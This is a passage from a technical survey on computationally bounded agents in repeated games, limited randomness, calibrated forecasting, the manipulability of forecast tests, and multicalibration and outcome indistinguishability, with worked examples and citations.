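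Ben-Porath's proof looks at each trip around the agent's circle. When a trip starts, everything the counterparty has learned is in its current state. From any particular state, its moves win about half the rounds against a random list, and the chance of doing noticeably better shrinks exponentially with n. A counterparty with m states has m chances of being in a state that happens to suit the list, but these add up to almost nothing unless m is exponential in n. For matching pennies, a standard inequality turns this argument into a limit on the counterparty's average gain:

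√(2 ln m / n) per round

If the agent has 1,000 states, the limit is about 0.17 for a counterparty with a million states and about 0.24 for one with a trillion.

Ben-Porath also showed that a large enough automaton can win everything by identifying the agent's automaton from its moves and then playing the best reply. His construction has about 10^24 states when n is 10 and each player has two moves. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, put the threshold for matching pennies near 2^n states. With slightly more than 2^n, the counterparty can predict almost every move, and with 1.999^n it still wins nearly every round. They left open how much the counterparty can earn with far fewer states, such as 1.2^n.

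The gap looks smaller when measured in memory. A computer needs only n bits of memory to have 2^n possible states. The agent has to store its list of n coin tosses, and the counterparty needs about as much memory to copy that list. An agent with a million stored tosses can limit a counterparty with 1,000 bits of memory to about 0.04 per round, but a counterparty with a megabyte could record the whole list and then win every round.

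Fortnow and Whang (1994), in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, prove a related result for ordinary programs, whose memory can grow as they run. They describe a polynomial-time program that learns to win every round of matching pennies against any deterministic automaton, within a number of rounds polynomial in the automaton's size.

All these results assume that the agent randomizes only once, when it chooses its automaton. If it could toss a fresh coin in each round, it would need only one state to break even on average against any opponent, so its protection ultimately comes from its supply of random bits.

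### Running out of randomness

Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada introduced strategic entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a strategy is. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a fixed move has none. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) explain in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* that an agent that plays n rounds of matching pennies with only (1 − γ)n bits of entropy loses at least γ per round to the best reply.

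An agent that is short of randomness should use it for fair coin tosses in some rounds rather than biased tosses in every round. With an average of half a bit per round, it can toss a fair coin in every second round and play heads in the others, for an average loss of 0.5 per round. A coin that lands heads 89% of the time also has half a bit of entropy, but an agent that used it in every round would lose an average of 0.78 per round.

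Entropy also limits how long a small automaton can resist exploitation. There are fewer than 2^21,000 automata with 1,000 states for this game, so a random choice among them supplies at most 21,000 bits. Over a million rounds, a counterparty with unlimited memory therefore wins at least 0.979 per round. Short games are safer, and Neyman and Spencer report a conjecture that even this counterparty gains almost nothing if the number of rounds grows more slowly than n log n, where n is the number of states.

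Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, give a short proof for an agent that has (1 − γ)n coin tosses to last n rounds. Such an agent has at most 2^((1−γ)n) ways to play. The counterparty lists them all, crosses out those that the agent's moves have ruled out, and predicts whichever move most of the remaining ones make. If a fraction p of them make that move, the counterparty expects to win 2p − 1 in that round. It also expects to learn H(p) bits about the agent's tosses, where

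H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For every p from 1/2 to 1, the sum of 2p − 1 and H(p) is at least 1, so winnings and bits learned add up to at least n over the whole game. Since there are only (1 − γ)n bits to learn, the winnings are at least γn. An agent that played 10,000 rounds with 128 random bits would lose at least 9,872.

### Stretching a short seed

The counterparty in this proof may have to search through 2^128 possibilities. An agent can take advantage of this by using its 128 bits as the seed of a pseudorandom generator and playing the output. An efficient counterparty can't win noticeably more than half the rounds, because its strategy would then distinguish the output from coin tosses, which no efficient test can do.

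Budinich and Fortnow show that this defense depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. If one-way functions exist and both players are limited to polynomial-size circuits, n^δ random bits are enough for n rounds, for any δ > 0. The agent's expected loss per round then falls faster than 1/n^k for every fixed k. Without one-way functions, every such generator is predictable, and players with so few random bits can't reach an equilibrium.

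A longer seed adds little work for the agent, and each extra bit doubles the work of a brute-force search. But the protection disappears once a counterparty can search all the seeds. After about 128 rounds, usually only one 128-bit seed would fit the agent's moves, and the counterparty would win every round from then on. A counterparty that discovered a flaw in the generator could do the same without a faster computer.

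Hubáček and colleagues extend the analysis to all two-player zero-sum games in which neither player has a move that is always at least as good as the others. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient counterparty can exploit any agent whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The counterparty reconstructs the agent's seed from its play. The gain they can prove is small because it comes from a single round. They leave open whether an efficient counterparty could gain a fixed amount in every round.

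An agent can also replace randomness with computing time. Budinich and Fortnow consider a counterparty whose circuits have at most n^k operations, for a fixed k. Under a further assumption about hard problems, an agent that can run longer than this needs a random seed whose length is proportional only to log n. But a seed this short has only polynomially many possible values, so a counterparty with enough extra time could try them all.

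Players may need hardly any randomness in games that are not zero-sum. Hubáček and colleagues add a cooperative move and a punishing move to matching pennies. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. A player who cheats gets 6 once, but the other can then punish them in every remaining round. The players can therefore cooperate until the last round and then toss one coin each, however long the game lasts. Neither player loses anything by being predictable in the earlier rounds, because the threat of punishment makes cheating unprofitable.

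### When the weaker player gains

Being predictable can even help an agent. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied repeated games between a player limited to finite automata and a player with unlimited computing power. They found that the weaker player can sometimes "blackmail" the stronger one, which they called the tyranny of the weak.

The prisoner's dilemma gives an example, with the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects). Suppose the agent uses this automaton, starting in state 1:

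| State | Agent's move | Next state if the counterparty cooperates | Next state if the counterparty defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 3 |

The counterparty's best reply is to cooperate in every round. Its payoff then alternates between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5, while the agent averages 4. If the counterparty always defects, it gets 1 per round. If it defects only when the agent cooperates, it gets 5 once every four rounds, an average of 1.25, because it has to cooperate through states 3 and 4 to return to state 1. The counterparty would prefer mutual cooperation in every round, which pays each player 3, but no amount of computing can get that from this automaton.

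Gilboa and Samet prove that the stronger player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every automaton it might face. In effect, the stronger player learns how the automaton works and then plays the best reply. The weaker agent can count on this when it chooses its automaton, so it has the advantage of a player who commits first.

The result assumes that the counterparty can lead the automaton from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang point out that without this assumption, an automaton could be "vengeful" and punish the counterparty forever for a move it made before it knew the automaton's rules. No strategy would then be best against every automaton.

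The counterparty must also be patient enough to learn what the agent requires. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton with n states that defects until its opponent plays one particular sequence of n − 1 moves. For any search method, some such sequence takes more than 2^(n−1) rounds to find. With 31 states, that is about a billion rounds. An agent that aims to profit from sticking to a fixed strategy should therefore make the moves it requires easy to discover.

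In zero-sum games, the weaker player can't gain from being predictable. Gilboa and Samet show that the stronger player can push an automaton's long-run payoff down to what it can guarantee itself, which in matching pennies means losing every round. In other games, the weaker player's advantage comes from being unable to change course, and a poor memory alone doesn't provide it. A counterparty that expects the agent's operator to replace the automaton after a run of bad results has a reason to hold out for better terms.

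### Charging for computing time

Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, let players compute for as long as they like but reduce their payoffs as time passes. They apply this model to the factoring game, which they credit to Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, whose *An Approach to Bounded Rationality* (2006) studies games in which using a strategy reduces a player's payoff. The agent sends a whole number and the counterparty tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. In standard game theory, where computing time doesn't affect payoffs, the counterparty always wins because it can eventually factor any number.

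Discounting multiplies the agent's payoff by (1 − ε)^t after t steps of computation, and the counterparty's by (1 − δ)^t. A player with a faster computer has a smaller discount rate. Fortnow and Santhanam give an example in which both players' payoffs halve every second. The discount rate per step is then about 10^−6 for a computer that performs 10^6 steps per second, and about 10^−12 for one that performs 10^12. Since the counterparty can get 1 by giving up immediately, it should try to factor the number only if it expects to finish within a second.

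To study the effect of better technology, Fortnow and Santhanam set δ = ε^c and let both rates shrink toward zero. If factoring an n-bit number takes well under n^c steps, the counterparty gets 2 in every equilibrium. If factoring typically takes much more than n^c steps, there is an equilibrium in which the agent sends a long random number, the counterparty gives up at once, and the agent gets 2.

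The advantage the counterparty needs therefore depends on the problem. In the example above, c is 2 and the agent would send about 50,000 digits. If factoring took n³ steps, the counterparty would need about two minutes and would give up. If c were 4, it could run 10^24 steps per second and would finish almost instantly. The fastest known factoring methods do not run in polynomial time, so with them no fixed c is enough once the numbers are large enough.

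Even when factoring is hard, there is another equilibrium in which the counterparty wins. Its program would factor any number by brute force, however long that took, so the agent sends the number 2. But if the agent sent a long number instead, the counterparty would lose nearly its whole payoff by running the program. Since the agent moves first, Fortnow and Santhanam expect it to steer play toward the equilibrium it prefers.

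Their model penalizes running time but not program size. If the counterparty has a sufficiently lower discount rate and can design a new program for each pair of rates, its program can include a table of every number the agent might send, along with each number's factors. The agent's winning equilibrium then fails, however hard factoring is. No real counterparty could store such a table for 50,000-digit numbers, but a counterparty could build one for short numbers before the game starts.

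## Calibration games and the testing of forecasters

An agent that plays matching pennies needs random moves to survive an opponent that can run its program, and an agent that makes forecasts needs them for much the same reason. In the calibration game, a forecaster states the probability p of some event in each of T rounds, while a counterparty decides whether the event will happen. Each then sees the other's choice. The forecaster's calibration error is

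Σ_p |m(p) − p · n(p)|

where n(p) is the number of rounds in which it said p, and m(p) is the number of those rounds in which the event happened. If it said 0.7 in 1,000 rounds and the event happened in 640 of them, those rounds add 60 to the error. A forecaster is calibrated in the long run if its error per round shrinks to zero. The game puts no limit on the counterparty's computing power.

### Why a deterministic forecaster fails

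In the 1980s, the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every sequence of outcomes. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, recounts Dawid's construction, in which the event happens whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and does not happen otherwise. A counterparty with a copy of the forecaster's program can do this by running the program before each round. The forecast then differs from the outcome by at least 0.5 in every round, so the absolute errors add up to at least 5,000 after 10,000 rounds.

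As with the share that pays 1 if its own price is below 0.5, a faster computer would not help.

### Randomized forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster that randomizes can be calibrated against any counterparty that can't see the current forecast before choosing the outcome. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected their paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that it was published in 1998, seven years after the technical report.

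*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives a small example of how randomizing helps. A forecaster gets a penalty point if the event happens after a forecast below 1/2, or does not happen after a forecast of 1/2 or more. Otherwise it gets a credit. Dawid's counterparty can give a deterministic forecaster a penalty in every round.

The randomizing forecaster says only 1/4 or 3/4. Let L be the excess of penalties over credits in the rounds when it said 1/4, and H the excess when it said 3/4, with a negative excess counted as zero. It says 1/4 with probability H/(H + L) and 3/4 otherwise. If H is zero, it says 3/4. If the event happens, L rises by 1 with probability H/(H + L), and H falls by 1 with probability L/(H + L). On average, the effects of these two changes on L² + H² cancel, apart from a remainder of at most 1 per round. The same is true if the event doesn't happen. After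 10,000 rounds, the expected value of L² + H² is therefore at most 10,000, so the expected excess of penalties is below about 142.

Hart's proof covers calibration in full but doesn't construct a forecaster. It begins with an easier game in which the forecaster knows the counterparty's strategy, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can therefore announce the event's probability in each round, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the error per round. Over T rounds, chance adds at most ½√(N/T) on average, so after N³ rounds the expected error is at most 1/N per round.

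The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the counterparty could use. Since the game is finite, the minimax theorem implies that the forecaster has one randomized strategy that is good against all of them. This strategy guarantees an expected error of at most 0.1 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

Solving the game directly to find that strategy is infeasible. According to *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a forecaster with 11 possible forecasts has 11^1,023 pure strategies even in a ten-round game. But other proofs give explicit methods that run in polynomial time.

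### Defensive forecasting

A forecaster can manage without randomness if the tests it has to pass respond smoothly to its forecasts. Vovk and colleagues express such tests as bets. In each round, a bettor announces a rule S(p), the number of shares it will buy at price p, with a negative number meaning that it sells. The forecaster then posts a price, and the bettor gains S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If S is continuous, the forecaster can always find a price at which the bettor gains nothing:

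- If S(p) is zero at some price, the forecaster posts that price and no trade takes place.
- If S(p) is positive at every price, the forecaster posts 1, and the bettor pays 1 for shares that are worth at most 1.
- If S(p) is negative at every price, the forecaster posts 0, and the bettor sells its shares for nothing.

A continuous function that is never zero can't change sign, so these cases cover every possibility. If S changes sign, binary search finds a zero to within a millionth in 20 steps.

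The bettor can have unlimited computing power because its rule, announced in advance, reveals what it knows. In the hard-bit bet, the rule would reveal the digit. A real counterparty would wait for the price before betting, so the forecaster instead defends itself against imaginary bettors of its own design. One might bet a small fraction ε of its capital on the event whenever the forecast is near 0.7, and another would bet against it. If forecasts near 0.7 are badly off, one of the two gets rich. Further pairs would do the same for other forecast values. The forecaster adds all their orders together and posts a price at which their combined capital can't grow.

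With 40 bettors that start with equal capital, none can ever multiply its money by more than 40. Vovk and colleagues show that if a bettor's capital has grown by a factor of at most C, the frequency of the event in the n rounds it bet on can exceed the forecasts, in the direction it bet, by at most roughly

(ln C)/(εn) + ε

With C = 40, ε = 0.05 and n = 2,000, this is about 0.09.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes defensive forecasting as correcting past mistakes rather than seeing into the future. For example, a forecaster who only has to match an event's overall frequency can forecast 1 if the event happened in the last round and 0 if it didn't. The sum of the forecasts then never differs from the number of times the event happened by more than 1, even if past outcomes are useless for predicting the next one.

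Dawid's construction still defeats this forecaster on the exact measure of calibration. The forecasts drift toward 0.5, with the event happening after 0.4999 and not after 0.5001. None of the imaginary bettors profits, because none can react very differently to two prices so close together. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) studies an error measure that likewise changes little when the forecasts change little. An agent that trades at its forecasts needs a stricter measure, because a counterparty that controls the outcome could buy at 0.4999, sell at 0.5001 and win about 0.5 every time. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that randomizing the forecasts works against bettors whose rules change abruptly with the price. Averaging a bettor's rule over nearby prices makes it continuous, so the deterministic method applies again.

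### How fast the error can shrink

For over two decades, the best known upper bound on total error was on the order of T^(2/3), the rate in Hart's proof. The best known lower bound was T^(1/2), the error that chance alone causes when the event is a fair coin toss. Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) raised it to T^0.54389 and brought the upper bound below T^(2/3) by an unspecified amount. This new lower bound holds even if the counterparty never looks at the forecasts.

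Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained a bound of T^0.662942288, the first explicit improvement on T^(2/3). Their proof also uses the minimax theorem, so it doesn't provide an efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) provides one but doesn't specify the exponent.

These improvements are small in practice. Ignoring constants, reaching an average error of 1% takes a million rounds at the old rate and about 860,000 at the new one. The lower bound does not rule out reaching it in about 24,000. By the same estimate, regret per round falls to 1% in about 10,000 rounds, so calibration is harder to achieve than low regret.

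The improvements come from making errors cancel. Suppose the event has happened more than 70% of the time after forecasts of 0.7. If its probability in the current round is 0.65, forecasting 0.7 again reduces the surplus on average. Dagan and colleagues model the cancellation of errors as a board game between a pointer and a labeler. In each round, the pointer picks an empty cell in a row of n cells, and the labeler writes a plus or a minus in it. The labeler may also erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to the right. Each cell represents a narrow range of forecasts, and each sign represents an uncancelled error. If the labeler can keep the number of signs after n rounds below n^(1−ε), up to a constant factor, the forecaster can achieve a total error of about T^(2/3−ε/18).

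### From calibration to swap regret

An agent that best responds to calibrated forecasts has almost no swap regret. Take the rounds in which the forecast was p, and let q be the fraction of them in which the event happened. The agent played the action with the highest expected payoff at probability p. Each action's average payoff over these rounds is a linear function of q, so if q equals p, no other action would have done better. If q differs from p, each action's average payoff differs from its forecast value by at most h|q − p|, where h is the payoff range. Another action can therefore have been better by at most twice that amount. Adding up over all forecasts gives

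swap regret per round ≤ 2h × calibration error per round

Low swap regret in turn keeps an optimizer close to its Stackelberg value.

Over 10,000 rounds, Hart's argument guarantees an expected calibration error of about 0.047 per round, which limits swap regret to about 0.09h. This limit doesn't depend on how many actions the agent has. With 1,000 actions, the bound for Blum and Mansour's method after 10,000 rounds is larger than h, so it guarantees nothing. The same forecasts also protect agents with different payoffs. But the argument above covers a single yes-or-no event, such as which of two moves an opponent will make. If the opponent has many moves, each forecast must give a probability for every move, and the number of possible forecasts grows very quickly with the number of moves.

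A particular agent does not need full calibration. For each action, its average forecast only has to match the frequency of the event over the rounds in which that action is the best response to the forecast, so an agent with three actions has only three averages to keep accurate. The expected payoffs it calculates for all the actions are then correct on average over each of those sets of rounds. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that if forecasts meet this condition, acting as if they were correct is the best policy against the worst case that the condition allows.

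### Calibrated ignorance

Foster and Vohra compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One always gives a 0.5 chance of rain, and the other gives 0 before dry days and 1 before wet days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella. A third forecaster who gives 0.1 before dry days and 0.9 before wet days is miscalibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.01, far better than the 0.25 of the forecaster who always gives 0.5.

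The swap regret guarantee doesn't rule out this kind of ignorance. If the forecaster always predicts 0.5, the agent takes the same action every day, and its swap regret compares that action only with other actions taken every day.

What an agent forecasts therefore matters as much as how well calibrated it is. Calibrated prices for the hard bit did not protect the agent. If it had instead forecast whether accepting the counterparty's next order would be profitable, calibration would have required nearly all of its forecasts to be close to zero, and its best response would have been to decline.

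### Sandroni's theorem

A test of forecasters should distinguish informed forecasters from uninformed ones. A reasonable test passes or fails a forecaster based on a finite record of forecasts and outcomes. Whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who states the true probabilities should pass with probability at least 1 − ε. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an uninformed forecaster who knows such a test can also pass it with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes.

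The proof again uses the minimax theorem. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy, it could state the true probabilities and pass. It must therefore have a randomized strategy that passes no matter what nature does. Foster and Vohra point out that keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example in which an uninformed forecaster can pass a test with a simple strategy. Suppose the test passes any forecaster who assigned the observed sequence a higher probability than a fair coin would. The uninformed forecaster picks one of the 2^n possible sequences of n outcomes at random and announces fair-coin probabilities conditional on that sequence not occurring. This makes every other sequence slightly more probable than under a fair coin, so the forecaster fails only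 if the excluded sequence occurs. With 20 rounds, the chance of that is about one in a million.

### Tests that require computation

Sandroni's forecaster may need an enormous amount of computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that runs in linear time but that an uninformed forecaster can be sure of passing only by solving computationally hard problems. The test reads the outcomes as a string of bits that encodes a number m followed by a list of possible factors. The forecaster fails if the list is the correct prime factorization of m and the forecaster's predictions, once m was known, gave those factors a probability below ε. Otherwise, the forecaster passes.

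A forecaster who states the true probabilities rarely fails, because factors with a true probability below ε appear less than a fraction ε of the time. But an uninformed forecaster that passes on every sequence must give the correct factors of every m a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor m by drawing random bits according to its forecasts until the correct factors appear, which would take about 1/ε attempts on average, or 20 when ε = 0.05. Fortnow and Vohra also construct a harder test, which an uninformed forecaster can pass only if it can solve every problem solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time, a class that includes all of NP.

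Hu and Shmaya go further by constructing a test, also fast to run, that an uninformed forecaster cannot be sure of passing with any computable strategy, however long the strategy takes. They also prove that a forecaster with access to an oracle for the halting problem could pass any computable test without knowing anything about nature. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops, and no computer can solve it in general.

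### When nature is efficient too

*Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that if nature is a polynomial-time algorithm, an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass every complete polynomial-time test with high probability. A test is complete if a forecaster who knows nature's distribution will probably pass it.

Part of the difference is that Fortnow and Vohra's main proof requires success on every sequence, including those that give the factors of a number nobody could factor efficiently. An efficient nature could not produce such a sequence from the number alone.

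Nature's running time doesn't fully explain the difference, however. Fortnow and Vohra observe that nature could choose two large primes at random, reveal their product and then reveal the primes. This takes little computation, but a forecaster that passes the factoring test against such a nature must be able to factor products of large primes on average. The forecaster's task is hard because it sees only the product, while nature has stored the primes.

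The theorem of Chung and colleagues therefore can't extend to a nature that keeps private information between rounds, unless factoring such products is easy. The two results are compatible if nature in their theorem has to calculate the odds of each outcome quickly from the public record alone. A forecaster with somewhat more time could then repeat any calculation nature makes. It would still not know which program nature runs, but it could assign weights to many candidate programs and adjust them as outcomes arrive, much as the exponential weights algorithm does with actions.

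An AI forecaster's passing a fast, known test is thus weak evidence of knowledge when the outcomes can be quickly calculated from public data. It is stronger evidence when the outcomes reveal a secret or the result of a long computation. Hard-bit markets have outcomes of the second kind, as do many real markets, since companies know their results before they publish them.

### Ways around the impossibility

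A tester who already knows something about how the outcomes are generated can design a better test. Pomatto considers tests that accept only forecasts from a known class of probability laws. For example, if the outcomes are repeated tosses of one coin with unknown bias, a forecaster must name the bias at the start, and the tosses will reveal a wrong guess. Pomatto proves that a class is testable exactly when some average of its laws is sufficiently different from every law in it. The best test compares the forecaster with an imaginary Bayesian who starts with that average, and passes the forecaster only if the forecaster gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the Bayesian did.

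A tester can also ask for more than one forecast per round. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that an uninformed forecaster can pass any test that uses only the forecasts actually made and the data observed so far, provided the test rarely rejects the truth. Some tests catch uninformed forecasters, but they require a complete theory at the outset, including forecasts for situations that may never arise. A tester with a copy of an AI forecaster's program can obtain such forecasts by running it on invented histories. However, the known tests of this kind are impractical. Fortnow and Vohra note that some can take an unlimited number of steps and others rely on the axiom of choice.

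Comparing forecasters with each other is more practical than testing one alone. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, if one does, to any desired precision and in a fixed number of rounds. But other work they cite shows that when neither forecaster knows them, both can still pass a comparative test with false forecasts.

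*Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) considers a tester who pays according to how well a theory performs, and an expert who knows the current state of the art rather than the true probabilities. If the expert can also acquire more information, tests can again distinguish experts from non-experts.

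## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007), someone who takes only bets that look favorable under a calibrated weather forecaster's probabilities can't lose money in the long run. This assumes that whoever offers the bets knows only the forecasts. The counterparty in the hard-bit bet knew more, so calibrated prices didn't protect the agent. Multicalibration extends calibration to cover counterparties that use other information in any of a specified class of ways.

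### Multicalibration as a limit on betting profits

Suppose that cases arrive from a fixed distribution. Each case has a description x, which both sides can see, and an outcome y, which is 1 or 0. The agent posts a price p for a share that pays y. The counterparty then buys b(x, p) shares, where b lies between −1 and 1 and a negative number means that it sells. Its expected profit per case is

E[b(x, p)(y − p)]

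The function b is a staking rule. An agent is multicalibrated over a class of staking rules if neither any rule in the class nor its reversal has expected profit above a small ε. This condition is called ordinary calibration when the class contains only rules whose stakes depend on the price, and multiaccuracy when the stakes depend only on x.

For example, suppose an agent trades shares that pay 1 if a flight is late. Half of the flights leave from airport A and half from airport B. At each airport, the agent prices the shares at 0.4 for half of the flights and at 0.6 for the other half. The table shows how many of the flights are late.

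| | Priced at 0.4 | Priced at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Airport A** | 20% | 80% |
| **Airport B** | 60% | 40% |

The prices are calibrated overall, because 40% of the flights priced at 0.4 are late, as are 60% of those priced at 0.6. They are also right on average at each airport, where the mean price and the fraction of late flights are both 0.5. A counterparty that uses only the price or only the airport therefore earns nothing on average. One that uses both can buy at airport A when the price is 0.6 and at airport B when it is 0.4, and sell otherwise. It earns an average of 0.2 per flight, or 2,000 over 10,000 flights.

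The agent can remove this profit by changing its prices to 0.2 and 0.8 at airport A and to 0.6 and 0.4 at airport B. Posting 0.5 for every flight would also make it multicalibrated over rules that use the airport and the price. But the agent must have had some way of telling the flights apart, such as weather reports, and a counterparty with the same reports would again win an average of 0.2 per flight against a price of 0.5. The class of staking rules therefore has to include any rule a counterparty is likely to use.

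The hard-bit bet is an extreme case. If no small circuit can predict the digit, a constant price of 0.5 is multicalibrated over every staking rule that a small circuit can compute. The counterparty still wins every round, because its staking rule requires factoring and is outside that class.

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. They were concerned about lenders that give everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. These predictions can be calibrated for the community as a whole but much too low for its creditworthy members. Multicalibration requires calibration on every group that a simple computation can identify, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. The groups may overlap.

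Their definition is stricter than the betting version. Among the members of a group who receive a prediction of v, the event has to happen at a rate within α of v, except in very small slices of the group. The betting version limits only the average profit over all cases. An agent that misprices 1% of its cases by 0.5 loses an average of 0.005 per case, which is within the limit if ε is 0.01.

An agent can also charge for trading. In *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020), a forecaster accepts bets at its stated probabilities but collects a spread of c on every share. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.02, a counterparty in the class expects to lose money if it trades one share on more than half of the cases. A counterparty that trades only on a few badly mispriced cases can still profit.

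### Correcting the predictor

An agent can become multicalibrated by repeatedly finding a profitable staking rule and moving its prices in the direction of the bets:

1. Start with a price of 0.5 for every case.
2. Look for a staking rule b in the class, or the reversal of one, with an expected profit g greater than ε.
3. If there is one, change the price of every case from p to p + g · b(x, p), replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.
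4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rule earns more than ε.

In the flight example, where the agent starts from prices of 0.4 and 0.6, a single correction gives exactly the right price for all four kinds of flight. The winning rule earns 0.2, so the agent raises its price by 0.2 wherever the rule buys and lowers it by 0.2 wherever the rule sells.

The number of corrections is limited because each one brings the prices closer to the true probabilities. Let p\*(x) be the true probability for case x, and let D be the average of (p\* − p)². Since the rule's expected profit g equals E[b(p\* − p)], and b² is at most 1,

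reduction in D ≥ 2g · E[b(p\* − p)] − g² · E[b²] ≥ 2g² − g² = g²

Keeping the prices between 0 and 1 can only reduce D further. At the starting price of 0.5, D is at most 1/4, and it can never be negative. Each correction lowers D by more than ε², so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 if ε is 0.05. The agent never needs to know p\*, and the limit holds even if no practical computer could calculate p\*.

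The final predictor must evaluate every staking rule the agent used in a correction. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) show that if circuits of size s can compute the rules, a circuit of size proportional to s/ε² can compute the prices. With ε at 0.05, the agent needs to be a few hundred times as large as the counterparties it guards against, however complicated the world is. For the stricter definition, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a larger bound on size, proportional to s/(α⁴γ), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.05, this is 200,000 times s, ignoring constants.

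Multicalibration requires little loss of accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any predictor there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared error is at most 6α higher. If making a predictor multicalibrated changes its predictions substantially, the new predictor is more accurate than the original.

#### The search for a profitable rule

Finding a profitable staking rule can be much harder than using it. Trying every rule takes time proportional to the number of rules, and there are exponentially many circuits of a given size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the search is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a learner must find a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance whenever some rule in the class does noticeably better than chance. Efficient methods exist for some simple classes, but in general, under standard cryptographic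 assumptions, the time needed grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of rules.

The agent also has to estimate profits from a limited number of past cases. Because it chooses each correction after seeing the results of earlier ones, reusing the same data may lead it to correct for coincidences in that data. Dwork and colleagues note that collecting fresh data for each correction requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ cases in total, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of rules. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce the data their own method needs by adding noise to the estimates, a technique from privacy research.

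*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) proves that whatever method the agent uses to learn from n cases, the best rule in a class can still, in the worst case, have an expected profit proportional to √(d/n), where d measures how rich the class is. To halve this profit, the agent needs four times as much data. A counterparty with more data can therefore beat the agent even if it computes no faster.

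### What the distinguisher sees

Dwork and colleagues reach a similar guarantee from cryptography. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes that the auditors' suppliers drew at random using the program's predictions. If no test in a given class can tell the two kinds of file apart with an advantage greater than ε, the program satisfies outcome indistinguishability. For a test A that outputs 1 or 0, the condition is

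|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε

where y is the real outcome and ỹ is 1 with probability p(x).

Each such test, or distinguisher, defines a staking rule. A bettor buys one share when the test would output 1 only for y = 1, and sells one when it would output 1 only for y = 0. The bettor's stake is A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), and its expected profit equals the difference between the two probabilities above. If an agent's predictions pass every test in the class, each corresponding bettor's expected profit is at most ε.

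Dwork and colleagues define four levels of outcome indistinguishability, which differ in what the distinguisher can access besides the case and its outcome. In the table, s is the size of the tests, q is the number of queries allowed per test, and d is the length of a case's description in bits.

| Level | What the distinguisher also sees | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | about s/ε² |
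| Sample access | The prediction for this case | about s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Predictions for up to q cases of its choice | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | The predictor's full program | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

No-access outcome indistinguishability corresponds to multiaccuracy, and sample-access outcome indistinguishability corresponds to multicalibration. A counterparty that sees a posted price before it trades has sample access. If it can ask the agent for quotes on hypothetical cases, it has oracle access. If it can download the agent's program, it has code access.

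The predictor gets much larger at the oracle level because computing each correction requires answering the winning test's queries. To answer them, the agent builds copies of its previous predictor into the new one, which multiplies the size by about 2q + 1, where q is the number of queries per test. If ε is 0.1, there may be 25 corrections, so with ten queries per test the size could grow by a factor of 21^25, or about 10^33.

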